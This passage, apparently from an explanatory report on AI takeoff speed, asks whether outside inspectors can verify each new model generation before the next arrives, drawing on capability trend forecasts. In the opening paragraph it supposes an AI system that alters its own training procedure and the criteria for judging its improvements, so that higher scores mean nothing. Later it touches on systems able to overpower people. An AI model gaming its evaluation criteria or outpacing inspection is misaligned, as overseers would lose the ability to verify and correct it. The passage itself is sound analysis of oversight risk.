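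Pu and colleagues warn that when a system alters the procedure that produces later versions, earlier verification results may no longer hold. They note that if the system can also alter the criteria for judging improvements, a higher score may mean only that the criteria have changed. Inspectors would then have to examine the procedure and the criteria for each new version, as well as the model itself.

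### How far the record supports a soft takeoff

Development since 2023 has so far looked more like the soft takeoff Hibbard expected, with small steps in general capability, than like Goertzel's single radical insight. The largest step between record-holding reasoning models on the Epoch index equaled about five months of progress at the present rate, and the arrival of reasoning models equaled about nine months at the earlier rate. Researchers have been able to study several generations of increasingly capable models, some of which have failed in public without causing a catastrophe.

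They have been less right about having time to inspect each step. In the same record, the success rate on one test rose from almost zero to more than half in six months, and one outside verdict arrived after the company had trained newer models. The record also comes mainly from released models and tasks with checkable answers. Every system in it was too weak to overpower people, so it contains no example of the step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

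Even if the trend holds, inspectors would have to prepare for a wide range of scores. On Epoch AI's trend line, a record-setting model at the start of 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% chance of falling between 166 and 176, a range that covers more than eight months of progress at the present rate. The trend also may not hold, since Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue as it is or accelerate dramatically. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

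If a company that has doubled its pace once stays at the new pace, it will make two years' worth of progress at the old rate in each calendar year. If the pace instead doubles again after each year's worth of such progress, the next year's worth will take six months, the one after it three months, and the one after that six weeks. Cotra describes a naive extrapolation of this kind as implying superintelligence within a year. A shortage of computing power or the time that experiments take could stop the compounding early, but the past year's data fit both paths. On the compounding path, inspectors who needed four months could finish within the six-month step but not within any later one.
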